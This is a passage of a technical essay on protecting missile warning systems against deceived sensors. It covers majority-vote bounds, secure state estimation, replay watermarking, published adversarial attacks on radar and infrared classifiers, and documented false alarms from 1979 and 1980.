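If an attacker can deceive at most q of the n sensors, and n is at least q + 1, at least one sensor still gives the right answer. So when all the sensors agree, their answer is right, and any false report causes a disagreement. If n equals q, the attacker can make every sensor agree on a wrong answer.

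If n is at least 2q + 1, at least q + 1 sensors are right and at most q are wrong, so the majority is right. With only 2q sensors, no rule can guarantee the right answer. Suppose half report a missile and half report nothing. Either there was a launch and the attacker hid it from one half, or there was no launch and the attacker faked one for the other half. Both explanations require q deceived sensors and produce the same reports, so whatever answer a rule gives is wrong in one of the two cases.

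| Number of sensors | Most deceived sensors that a disagreement always exposes | Most deceived sensors that a majority always outvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The same numbers apply to error-correcting codes, which protect a message by repeating parts of it. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) uses this connection to prove the field's main theorem another way.

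A designer can also protect more against one kind of mistake than the other. If the system raises an alarm when at least k of its n sensors report a missile, it withstands up to k − 1 faked reports and up to n − k suppressed ones. These two numbers add up to n − 1 for any k. This is the separation limit again, measured in number of sensors instead of by a norm. With two sensors, requiring both to report a missile protects against one faked report but not against one suppressed one.

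Openly silencing a sensor does less damage than deceiving it. If a warning centre knows that noise jamming has blinded a radar, it can ignore that radar and count the rest. If e of n sensors are silenced and q are deceived, the majority of those still reporting is right when n is at least 2q + e + 1. Five sensors can therefore tolerate either two deceived sensors or four silenced ones.

### Sensors that measure only part of the state

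Most sensors can't settle everything alone. Control theory describes a target by its state, a list of numbers such as its position and speed. Fawzi and colleagues use the standard linear model:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state and y is the list of sensor readings. A describes how the state changes from one reading to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The false data e can take any value in the entries for deceived sensors and is zero in the others.

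A system is observable if correct readings over time determine its state. A steadily moving target is observable with a radar that measures only distance, because two readings also give the target's speed. It isn't observable if the radar measures only speed, because the readings never show where the target started.

Without noise, the state can be recovered despite any q deceived sensors exactly when the system stays observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. Recovery fails when two different states both fit the readings, each with its own set of up to q deceived sensors. Together the two sets contain at most 2q sensors. All the other sensors give the same readings in both states, so the system isn't observable from them alone. Conversely, if two states differ only in the readings of 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify half of those readings in one state and the other half in the other,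 making the two states look the same.

For example, three radars might measure the distance to a target moving along a line, while two others measure only its speed. If each of the five could determine the target's distance on its own, the system would withstand two deceived sensors. It withstands only one, because an attacker who adds 50 kilometres to two of the three distance readings leaves the one true reading in the minority, and the speed readings fit either distance.

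Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate deception of fewer than half their sensors, and that none can tolerate half or more. The exceptions are systems like the one above, in which some sensors provide no information about part of the state. Finding the limit for a particular system may require checking every subset of its sensors. Five sensors have 32 subsets and 20 have about a million, so this is feasible for a small warning network.

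A program can recover the state by searching for the smallest set of deceived sensors that would explain the readings. This search becomes impractical with many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors. If three sensors read 10, 10 and 1,000, this method gives 10, while the ordinary average is 340. In more complicated systems, the faster method may tolerate fewer deceived sensors than the full search.

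The theory assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that hijacking a sensor takes time, but a jammer or laser can quickly switch from one sensor to another. In missile warning, q therefore has to include every sensor that the attacker deceives at any point during the observation. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019) warn in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* that the estimators in this literature, including their own, fail if the set of deceived sensors changes.

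A missile's thrust makes the task harder, because the observer doesn't know how the missile will accelerate. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) proves a stricter condition for systems in which the attacker also controls some of the inputs that drive the motion. The remaining sensors must then provide enough information to determine the state even when those inputs are unknown. A tracker could treat thrust as one of these unknown inputs.

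### Noise and the time it takes to detect deception

Real sensors disagree slightly even when nobody is deceiving them, so a small disagreement doesn't prove an attack. Mishra and colleagues deal with this as follows:

1. List every group of n − q sensors.
2. Combine each group's readings into a running estimate of the state with a Kalman filter, the standard tool for this.
3. Over a period of time, compare the group's readings with what its estimate predicts.
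4. Accept a group if the differences are no larger than noise alone would cause.

At least one group contains no deceived sensors, and it will very probably pass if the period is long enough. A group with a deceived sensor may also pass, but only if the false data barely increase the error of the estimate. The final error is at most slightly larger than the error of the least accurate group of n − q undeceived sensors. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker can always make the deceived sensors useless by setting their readings to zero.

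Smaller deceptions take longer to detect. Suppose two sensors have independent noise with standard deviation σ, and an attacker shifts one of them by σ/2. The difference between their averages over N readings has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/N), so the shift reaches three standard deviations only after 72 readings, or 72 seconds of the burn at one reading per second. A shift of 5σ would exceed three standard deviations in a single reading.

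Ren and colleagues point out that this procedure gives no estimate until the period is over, and that sometimes no group passes. They prove that, for identical sensors, a simpler rule is optimal in the long run. It averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the q highest and q lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. If five sensors average 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 500, and q is 1, the rule discards 9.8 and 500 and returns 10.13.

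*Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) extends these guarantees to a class of nonlinear systems with irregularly timed readings. The bound on the estimator's error depends on noise and other disturbances but not on the size of the attack.

For a yes-or-no warning, the majority guarantee is only probabilistic when sensors are noisy. Suppose three independent sensors each detect 90 percent of launches and give a false report on 1 percent of occasions when there is no launch. Without an attack, a majority detects 97.2 percent of launches and gives a false alarm on about 0.03 percent of occasions without a launch. If an attacker hides a launch from one sensor, both others must detect it, and the detection rate falls to 81 percent. If the attacker makes one sensor report a missile, a false report from either of the others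 is enough for a false alarm, and the false alarm rate rises to about 2 percent.

### What counts as a separate sensor

If an attacker deceives either an infrared satellite or a radar, the disagreement between the two sensors exposes the deception but doesn't show which sensor is right. During the first eleven minutes of the generic flight described earlier, only infrared data is available, so even one deception can go unnoticed because the lack of a radar detection doesn't contradict the satellite.

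With two satellites and two radars, n is 4, so the other three sensors should outvote any one that is deceived. But both satellites detect heat, so one false heat source may deceive them both and split the reports two against two.

A list of the groups of sensors that an attacker could deceive together is therefore more useful than a single number q. The attack always causes a disagreement if no group on the list contains every sensor. The reports always determine the right answer if no two groups on the list together contain every sensor. The proof is the same as for 2q sensors: if two groups together contain every sensor, deceiving either one alone could produce the same reports. The two satellites form one such group and the two radars another, and together they contain every sensor. Adding satellites or radars doesn't change this if the attacker can deceive all sensors of one type at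 once.

If two types of sensor disagree, a third type that relies on different physics could show which one is being deceived, provided that the attacker can deceive only one type. Such a sensor is hard to find for a missile in flight. The nuclear detonation sensors that Nuño and Standley pair with infrared sensors can report only after an explosion.

Adding more sensors does not help if the decoy is a real rocket. A rocket without a warhead still produces a hot plume and a radar echo, so every sensor correctly detects a rocket. Together, the readings may wrongly suggest that an attack has begun, and the agreement between sensors makes that conclusion more convincing.

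Both q and the list of groups have to come from outside the mathematics. According to Ren and colleagues, q can come from prior knowledge of how good each sensor is, or from a decision about how much resilience to build in. They say their estimator fails if the attacker controls more than q sensors. When an attacker deceives two of three sensors in the same way, a majority vote gives the wrong answer and makes the one correct sensor look faulty. This looks the same as a successful defence against one deceived sensor. Confidence in q therefore has to come from intelligence about the adversary, which can be wrong or out of date.

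### Secret signals against replay

A replay attack can deceive every sensor at once if the attacker controls the links that carry their data. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares it to intruders playing back recorded security camera video while they work. If the system was running normally during the recording, the replayed data have the same statistics as real data, so a detector that only looks for unusual readings will find none. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, show that such passive detectors can also fail against attackers who know how the system behaves.

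Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking in 2009 to detect replayed recordings. The operator adds a small, secret random signal to the system's controls and tests whether the measurements reflect it. For example, a factory could vary a heater's power slightly and check that the temperature readings follow. A recording contains the effects of an earlier signal, so it doesn't match the current one.

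Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, derive the test. For a single sensor, it is

g = (y − γ)² / W − y² / (W + U)

Here y is the reading minus its normal average, and γ is the effect that the secret signal should have on it. U is the variance of that effect, and W is the variance from all other causes. The first term is large if the reading doesn't fit the secret signal. The second term measures how poorly the reading fits the alternative, that it is unrelated to the signal. The system raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold, which the operator chooses based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

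Suppose W = 1, U = 4 and the secret signal should currently raise the reading by 2. A genuine reading of 2.3 gives g = 0.09 − 1.06, or about −1. A replayed reading of −1.5 gives g = 12.25 − 0.45, or about 11.8. On average, g is 0 for genuine readings and 2U/W for replayed ones, which is 8 here.

A signal this strong degrades performance because it raises the total variance of the reading from 1 to 5. With U = 0.1, the variance rises by only 10 percent, but the average g under replay falls to 0.2. A single genuine reading's g has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the average under replay must cover about 80 independent readings to be three standard deviations above normal. Liu and colleagues choose the signal that makes detection easiest for a given loss of performance. In their simulation, the test raised no alarms before the replay began and then raised one at about 5.3 percent of time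 steps. If the steps were independent, it would take 43 of them to reach a 90 percent chance of at least one alarm.

*Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) describes newer tests that also check whether the secret signal is correlated with the errors in the predicted readings. If it is, the readings don't reflect the signal as they should. These tests are certain to detect a replay that goes on forever, but Porter and colleagues note that they aren't guaranteed to detect one that stops. An attacker hiding a launch from infrared sensors needs to keep up the replay for only a few minutes.

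A watermark shows that data are recent, but recent data can still be false. An attacker who can alter live data could remove the signs of a launch and leave the effects of the secret signal in place.

### Radar challenges and authenticated links

A radar can add a secret signal to its own pulses, although a warning system can't add one to the motion of a missile it doesn't control. If the radar chooses each pulse at random from 16 waveforms, an echo recorded earlier has a one-in-16 chance of matching the current pulse. The chance of matching ten pulses in a row is about one in a trillion.

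Unpredictable pulses don't stop a deception jammer that receives the current pulse and sends it back, because the copy has the right waveform. However, false targets made this way always appear farther away than the jammer. The jammer can't send an unpredictable pulse before receiving it, so the copy can't arrive earlier than an echo from the jammer itself.

A radar can also skip a pulse at random and check whether it still receives an echo. PyCRA, which Yasser Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, applies this idea to active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. If the sensor still receives a signal after it has stopped transmitting, something else must be producing it. Skipping one pulse in 20 reduces the transmitted energy by only 5 percent, or about 0.2 decibels.

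The method depends on the attacker reacting too slowly. Hocheol Shin and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker with faster electronics than the sensor can notice the missing signal and stop transmitting before the sensor takes its next sample. If the attacker stops within one microsecond and the sensor samples every ten, most challenges will fail to detect the attack. Faster sampling helps the defender, but the attacker can respond with faster electronics. A jammer that only sends back the pulses it receives passes the test because it sends nothing when the sensor skips a pulse. A physical decoy also passes, since it reflects pulses as any other object does.

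An infrared satellite has no equivalent test because its sensor emits nothing. It could secretly shift its pointing by a fraction of a pixel from frame to frame, so that old frames inserted into its data would show the wrong shifts. But a false heat source on the ground would shift with the rest of the scene and pass this check.

Message authentication is a simpler way to stop replay on a data link. The satellite and the ground station share a secret key, which the satellite uses to calculate a short code from each frame's image, time and serial number. It sends the code with the frame. The ground station repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the codes differ, the time is too old or it has already received that serial number. These checks catch an old frame replayed unchanged, and an attacker who changes the time or serial number can't calculate a matching code without the key.

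An attacker can still block the link, but the missing serial numbers will reveal the gap. Authentication fails if the attacker steals the key or alters the image before the satellite calculates the code. It also doesn't protect against false light or radio waves that reach the sensor, because the satellite will give a frame showing a false plume a valid code, just as it would for a real launch.

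## Laboratory attacks on radar, radio, infrared and fused-sensor models

A valid authentication code shows that a frame came from the right satellite, but a classifier still has to work out what is in the frame. Researchers have measured how often attacks make learned classifiers fail. The experiments closest to missile warning use simulated radar pulses, radio signals, thermal cameras and the sensors of self-driving cars. None involves a missile or a warning sensor, so the reasons the attacks succeed or fail are more useful than their success rates, which don't carry over to a warning system.

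### Small changes to a jamming signal

Xing and colleagues attacked networks that identify the type of jamming a radar is receiving. A radar can use this information to choose a countermeasure, so a wrong identification may lead to a poor choice. Records of real engagements are secret, so the team simulated ten types of jamming, four of them mixtures. Each signal had 2,000 samples with two numbers per sample, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each of the nine networks correctly identified more than 98 percent of the unaltered test signals.

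The attacker can't look inside the radar's network, so they train a substitute, design a small perturbation that fools it, and hope the perturbation also fools the radar's network. Xing and colleagues used each of the nine networks as a substitute against the other eight. Their method succeeded on 67.0 percent of signals on average, compared with 56.7 percent for the best of eight earlier methods.

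The attacks' success depended on the designs of the two networks. Convolutional networks detect local patterns, recurrent networks process a signal step by step, and transformers compare all parts of the signal with one another.

| Attacker's substitute | Radar's network | Best earlier method overall | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.6% | 52.7% |
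| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.4% | 71.2% |

Transformers were the hardest to fool from a different design, but the new method still succeeded on 43 to 53 percent of signals.

A certificate could stop this attack, because the perturbation changes no entry by more than 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.025, or about 6/255, which is less than the 8/255 that Gowal and colleagues certified on small photographs. An L2 certificate would need a much larger radius, about 3.2, because each signal has 4,000 numbers and the perturbation's L2 size can reach 0.05 × √4,000. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 0.83. Noise at that level has about 1.4 times the power of a steady signal at full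 strength.

Even then, the certificate would only guarantee that the network keeps classifying the jamming the same way. The false targets the jamming creates would still appear on the radar.

The perturbation may also be easier to notice than Xing and colleagues suggest. They describe it as hidden within the rounding noise of the radar's electronics, but an 8-bit converter divides the range from −1 to 1 into steps of about 0.008, so a change of 0.05 is about six steps. In their example of a signal after pulse compression, the peak of the false target was unchanged, but the average power away from the peaks rose by 5.8 dB, almost a factor of four. They consider this tolerable for a radar that adjusts its detection threshold to the background, but a defender who monitors the background might notice it.

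Nobody transmitted these signals over the air. The simulation also left out terrain reflections and the frequency spread caused by fast-moving platforms. Calculating one perturbation took 0.8 seconds on average, but Xing and colleagues say electronic warfare can require a response within microseconds.

### Timing, distance and strong jamming

Small perturbations often fail if they reach the sensor at the wrong moment. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) used a radar with a range of six to ten metres to record cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus. Their network classified 99.3 percent of the test signals correctly. Standard attacks that changed each entry by at most 0.005 fooled it 96 to 98 percent of the time. A single noise pattern applied to all signals, with a limit of 0.05, succeeded about 90 percent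 of the time.

These rates are for noise that lines up exactly with the echo. When Guesmi and Alouani delayed the noise by a random amount, the success rates fell sharply, and the weakest attacks stopped working. So they designed a noise pattern that does not need to line up with the echo.

Distance and obstacles cause a similar problem, because they weaken a radio signal and shift its phase on the way to the receiver. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated these effects for networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. Perturbations designed without accounting for the path to the receiver failed. Those designed for one receiver had no effect on another, but a perturbation designed for both could fool them at once.

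This gives two radars at different sites some protection against small perturbations, since the attacker has to allow for both paths, but it is not a lasting defence. Xing and colleagues took 256 signals on which attacks had already worked and added delays of up to 30 samples or an arbitrary change of phase. Xing and colleagues' own perturbations still worked every time, while the success rate of earlier methods fell to about 72 percent at some settings. Real transmissions may be harder to predict than these simulated ones, but the attacker can prepare for any distortion that can be simulated well.

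A network can also cope with jamming far stronger than these perturbations if it was trained on the same kind of jamming. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to recognise aircraft by their range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an aircraft reflects along the radar's line of sight. One to four types of simulated jamming were active at a time. With jamming at ten times the target's energy, the network identified 12 simulated aircraft types with close to 90 percent accuracy. When random noise was also ten times as strong as the target, accuracy was about 76 percent. On measured profiles of three aircraft, accuracy reached 96 percent with jamming at roughly 3 to 32 times the target's energy.

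No certificate could cover jamming this strong. If two aircraft have profiles of equal energy that don't overlap, the profiles are √2 times their own norm apart. Equal certificates for the two can therefore each have a radius of at most 0.71 times that norm, which corresponds to half the target's energy. Zhao and colleagues reached 90 percent accuracy at 20 times that energy.

The two results are compatible because a certificate covers the most damaging change of a given energy, whereas the test used typical examples of four types of jamming that the network had seen in training. An attacker with ten times the target's energy could in principle replace one aircraft's profile with another's. Zhao and colleagues also tested the network on aircraft types missing from its training, but not on new types of jamming. For missile warning, their result suggests that training on expected types of jamming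 may be more useful than a small certified radius, provided that the adversary uses those types.

### Certified radio classifiers

Kim and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing on signals that an attacker had already altered. Their procedure classified 20 noisy copies of each signal and returned the majority label only if it was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. In one example, the attack had changed the model's answer from correct to wrong, but all 20 noisy copies received the correct label, so the procedure returned and certified that label. In another, 14 copies received the correct label and six the wrong one. The procedure abstained because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11.5 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent threshold.

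With only 20 copies, the largest possible radius at 95 percent confidence is about 1.08σ, or 0.0011 for this experiment's σ of 0.001. A radar could easily process more copies, but a useful radius would also need much more noise.

Zhang and colleagues, who combined smoothing with a filter, used 10,000 noisy copies of each input. At their confidence level of 99.9 percent, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.2σ, reached when all the copies are classified the same way. They describe 0.001 as both σ and the noise variance. The limit is about 0.0032 if it is σ, or about 0.10 if it is the variance, which would make σ about 0.032. They mention radii such as 0.01 and 0.02, which are possible only if 0.001 is the variance.

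The difference matters because the higher limit is about 32 times the lower one. The smallest perturbation limit in the paper's tests against attacks was 0.005, which is outside the lower limit but inside the higher one. Working out how much jamming the classifier can withstand also requires the size of the signals, which the paper doesn't state. For a signal with a norm of 1, a radius of 0.0032 covers interference up to 50 dB below the signal, and a radius of 0.10 covers it up to 20 dB below. For a signal with a norm of 10, those figures become 70 dB and 40 dB below. To compare the certified radius with a jammer, a radar engineer would need it as a share of the signal's norm, or in decibels relative to the signal.

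### Certificates for wrong answers

*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can make a classifier give a wrong label with a valid certificate. The attack made smooth changes to the colours and shading of photographs. These changes were far larger than the certified radii, but the photographs still looked natural to people. Classifiers protected by smoothing or by interval bounds mislabelled the altered photographs, with certificates comparable to those for ordinary photographs. The proofs remained correct because each original photograph lay outside the certified radius around its altered copy.

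This attack resembles spoofing more than most small-perturbation attacks do. A deception jammer doesn't have to keep its false echo close to the empty background, and it benefits from making the echo as similar to a real one as it can. If the noisy copies of a false echo and a real one receive the same share of votes for "missile", both echoes get the same certified radius. A large certified radius is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine. A small radius isn't evidence of an attack either, because faint launches also lie close to the background.

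### A classical test behind the network

One way to defend a neural network is to check its answers with the kind of statistical test engineers used to detect signals before neural networks. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (Wang and Sahay, 2025) does this for an array of eight receivers, which must detect a new signal amid interference and noise or determine which of 61 directions the signal comes from. The network produces an answer first, and the rest of the system proceeds on it. Meanwhile, the slower generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT) compares how well the data fit two explanations, one with the new signal and one without it. If the two results differ, the system starts again from the test's answer.

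The test depends on the covariance of the readings, which describes how the readings at each pair of receivers vary together. Let Z be the table of readings, after subtracting their averages, and let δ be the attacker's change. Apart from a constant factor, the covariance is Z multiplied by its own transpose, Zᴴ (for complex numbers, the signs of the imaginary parts also flip). The attack changes it by

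(Z + δ)(Z + δ)ᴴ − ZZᴴ = Zδᴴ + δZᴴ + δδᴴ

If δ is r times the size of Z, where size means the most a matrix can stretch a vector, the covariance changes by at most 2r + r² times its own size. This limit is about 2 percent when r is 0.01 and 21 percent when r is 0.1. It holds for every perturbation of that size, including one designed by an attacker who knows the test. When r is 10, the limit is 120 times the size of the original covariance, so it offers no protection.

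The bound limits the change in the covariance, but it is not yet a certificate because it doesn't rule out a change in the decision. If the test's result is just above its threshold, a tiny change can reverse the decision. Wang and Sahay argue that a small change in the covariance changes the result only slightly, but they don't calculate a radius within which the decision must stay the same. Such a radius would have to account for the distance to the threshold, as the margin does in a Lipschitz network.

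In simulations, the network's accuracy fell as the perturbations grew, while the test remained accurate. However, the attacks were designed to fool the network, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the test would be against attacks designed to fool the test. Wang and Sahay also write that an attacker can't corrupt the final decision because the test always determines it, but this is true only if the test is right.

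They exclude attackers who violate the test's statistical assumptions, as a jammer can. For detection, the system compares the covariance in a recent period with that in an earlier one. With eight receivers, long periods and no change in the signals, the result is about 8. If a jammer with 100 times the noise power at each receiver switches on between the two periods, the result rises to about 8 + 8 × 100, or 808. The test correctly detects a new signal but can't identify it as jamming.

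The arrangement would still suit a warning system in one respect, since it provides a fast answer and a slower check that uses different mathematics. But both use the same readings, so the check doesn't count as a second sensor. An attacker can also remove the speed advantage by making the two answers disagree, because the system then has to wait for the slower one. If a warning has already gone out based on the fast answer, somebody has to withdraw it.

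### Heat sources and infrared cameras

An attacker can use small heat sources to create a pattern in infrared images. For *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (2021), Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues recorded thermal video of people carrying a board fitted with small light bulbs, and used a neural network to detect the people. The board reduced the detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed people and false detections, by 34.5 percent. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 14.9 percent.

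More than two fifths of the effect therefore required no knowledge of the network, because a blank board covers part of a person. The pattern produced the rest. Such a pattern works only if the camera can resolve the board, whereas a distant plume may fill a single pixel. An attacker trying to imitate or hide that plume can control the pixel's brightness and how it changes over time, but can't draw a shape inside it.

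### Deceiving one of two sensors

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who can inject false points into a car's lidar but can't affect its camera and doesn't know which algorithm the car uses. They tested eight algorithms, three that use lidar alone and five that combine it with a camera, mostly on real driving data with simulated false points.

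Combining the sensors protected well against spoofing at first. When the attacker placed a false vehicle without considering the camera's view, three of the four fusion algorithms accepted it in less than about 5 percent of cases. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

The protection disappeared when the attacker took the camera's view into account. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so its image is consistent with false points placed in line with a real vehicle, whether closer or farther away. All eight algorithms were vulnerable to this attack. In the main experiment, the attacker could create a false vehicle nearly 100 percent of the time against six of the seven algorithms when the target vehicle was 15 to 60 metres away. The seventh was somewhat more resistant between 40 and 60 metres. At 35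 metres, the attacker could also hide about half of the real vehicles from every algorithm except EPNet.

These figures are a best case for the attacker because Hallyburton and colleagues counted a vehicle as vulnerable if at least one of many combinations of position and number of false points worked. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which combination to choose. They showed with real hardware that a spoofer can place false points at chosen distances behind a car, but didn't fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofer and the target moving.

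One of the defences they tested created a new weakness. It discards an object if too many laser pulses seem to pass through it, because a solid vehicle would block them. An attacker could make pulses seem to pass through a real vehicle, and at 50 metres the system discarded the real vehicle in more than 40 percent of cases. A missile warning filter that removes suspected decoys could have the same weakness. An attacker who learns what makes the filter reject an object can give a real warhead that feature.

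A single infrared satellite, like the camera, measures direction but not distance, so a false radar echo anywhere along the line from the satellite to a real plume would agree with the satellite's image. A second satellite at a different angle would fix the plume's position and expose most such echoes. However, the radar often detects a missile only after its engines have stopped. The system then has to compare the echo with a predicted path, and the less precise the prediction, the farther a false echo can be from the real missile and still pass. If the prediction may be wrong by 50 kilometres, a false echo 40 kilometres away can pass.

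The value of a second sensor therefore depends on which quantities both sensors measure, because they can disagree only about something that both observe or predict. The certificates from Huang and colleagues don't solve this problem, since they cover a real car turning or moving, not the addition of a false one.

### How feasible are these attacks?

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered an adversary trying to hide a valuable object from a system that combines camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the department than academic research implies.

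Their own experiment shows that knowing little about the network does little to hinder a purely digital attack. They trained a network to 73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then attacked it using different amounts of knowledge about it.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Design, training data and all the weights | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
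| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the network reduced its accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for one who knew everything about it. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 percent. An attacker who knows less needs more effort to collect and label suitable training data, but keeping the network's design secret gives little protection by itself.

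The sceptical argument is stronger on how an attack would be delivered. An adversary who can edit pixels inside the defender's computers could already do worse things. An adversary without that access has to alter the object itself or the signals it emits. Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that there are often cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide an object than designing an attack on the network.

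This applies even more to a warning satellite. If each pixel covers five kilometres, an attacker on the ground would have to control the brightness of an area 160 kilometres across to slightly change every pixel in a 32-by-32 patch. A laser, a false heat source or a radar jammer is a much simpler way to affect the data. This difficulty is a reason to worry less about the small perturbations that certificates usually cover, but not about spoofing.

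The RAND study was also limited to attacks that hide objects, and left decoys and false detections to future work. The researchers expected combining several sensors to reduce the risk further. Hallyburton and colleagues' results agree with this for a careless attacker, but not for one who makes the false data consistent with the other sensor's data.

They also point out that defenders can often update a model easily after detecting an attack. In their account, detection takes an unpredictable amount of time, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and installing new software takes hours. Updating may work in a long conflict, where both sides adapt repeatedly, but a missile flight lasts about 30 minutes, so an attack that works once could succeed before anyone can respond.

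One defence RAND considered is to keep spare models in reserve. The defender divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and replaces the model in use if an adversary may have stolen its weights. Each model learns from less data, and RAND's tests suggested that the defence usually does more harm than good. It would be an especially poor fit for missile warning, where examples of real launches are already scarce. Replacing the model would also only take away the attacker's knowledge of the network, which made a difference of ten percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

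An adversary may also be able to interfere before the network is in use. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites several studies on backdoors in AI that analyzes satellite images. Backdoors are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network during training, and the network behaves normally until the trigger appears in an image. A certificate still holds for such a network, because the proof applies to the finished weights however they were trained. It rules out any trigger smaller than the certified radius, but a larger one, such as a bright spot in a particular corner of the frame, could still change the network's output.

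## What false alarms, jamming and decoys on record show

Nobody has published a case of a learned classifier failing in a missile warning system, through a hidden trigger or otherwise. Older systems have raised false alarms, and four of these alarms are documented well enough to show what misled the system: two American ones in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. None is known to have involved a learned classifier, and nobody has shown that an adversary caused any of them. They matter here because a classifier in the same place would have received the same input.

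American command posts routinely had to judge doubtful signals. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine conferences between the posts in the 18 months to June 1980. All followed a real detection by a sensor or a change to the sensors. Another 147 conferences, about two a week, dealt with possible threats to North America. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, only four times. They had never convened the highest level, which includes the president.

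Two of those four conferences concerned real objects, and the other two concerned false data. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from submarines for training, and the possible flight paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, records that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

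### 1979: a simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass missile attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. A test scenario had accidentally entered the live warning system, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the warning was false.

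The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officials there noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

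That figure may be too favourable. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown was reassuring the president about a system that his own department ran. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

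Newspapers reported that someone had caused the false alarm at NORAD by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's computers were being tested with software that simulated an attack when its output moved into the regular warning display, and nobody could explain why. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get one for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

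The event was in effect an accidental replay, although the data came from a simulation instead of a recording. It added an entire simulated attack to the input. A classifier that correctly recognised real attacks would probably have labelled the simulated one an attack too, possibly with a large certified radius. Officials discovered the error by comparing the display with data that had reached them by another route.

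Soviet crews made similar mistakes. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a radar commander in the Far East who, during a senior party official's visit in January 1978, ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff, the top of the military command. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a Soviet system processed an American missile trajectory, included only for calibration, as real. That makes three such events in two countries within 22 months.

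### 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

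Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts.

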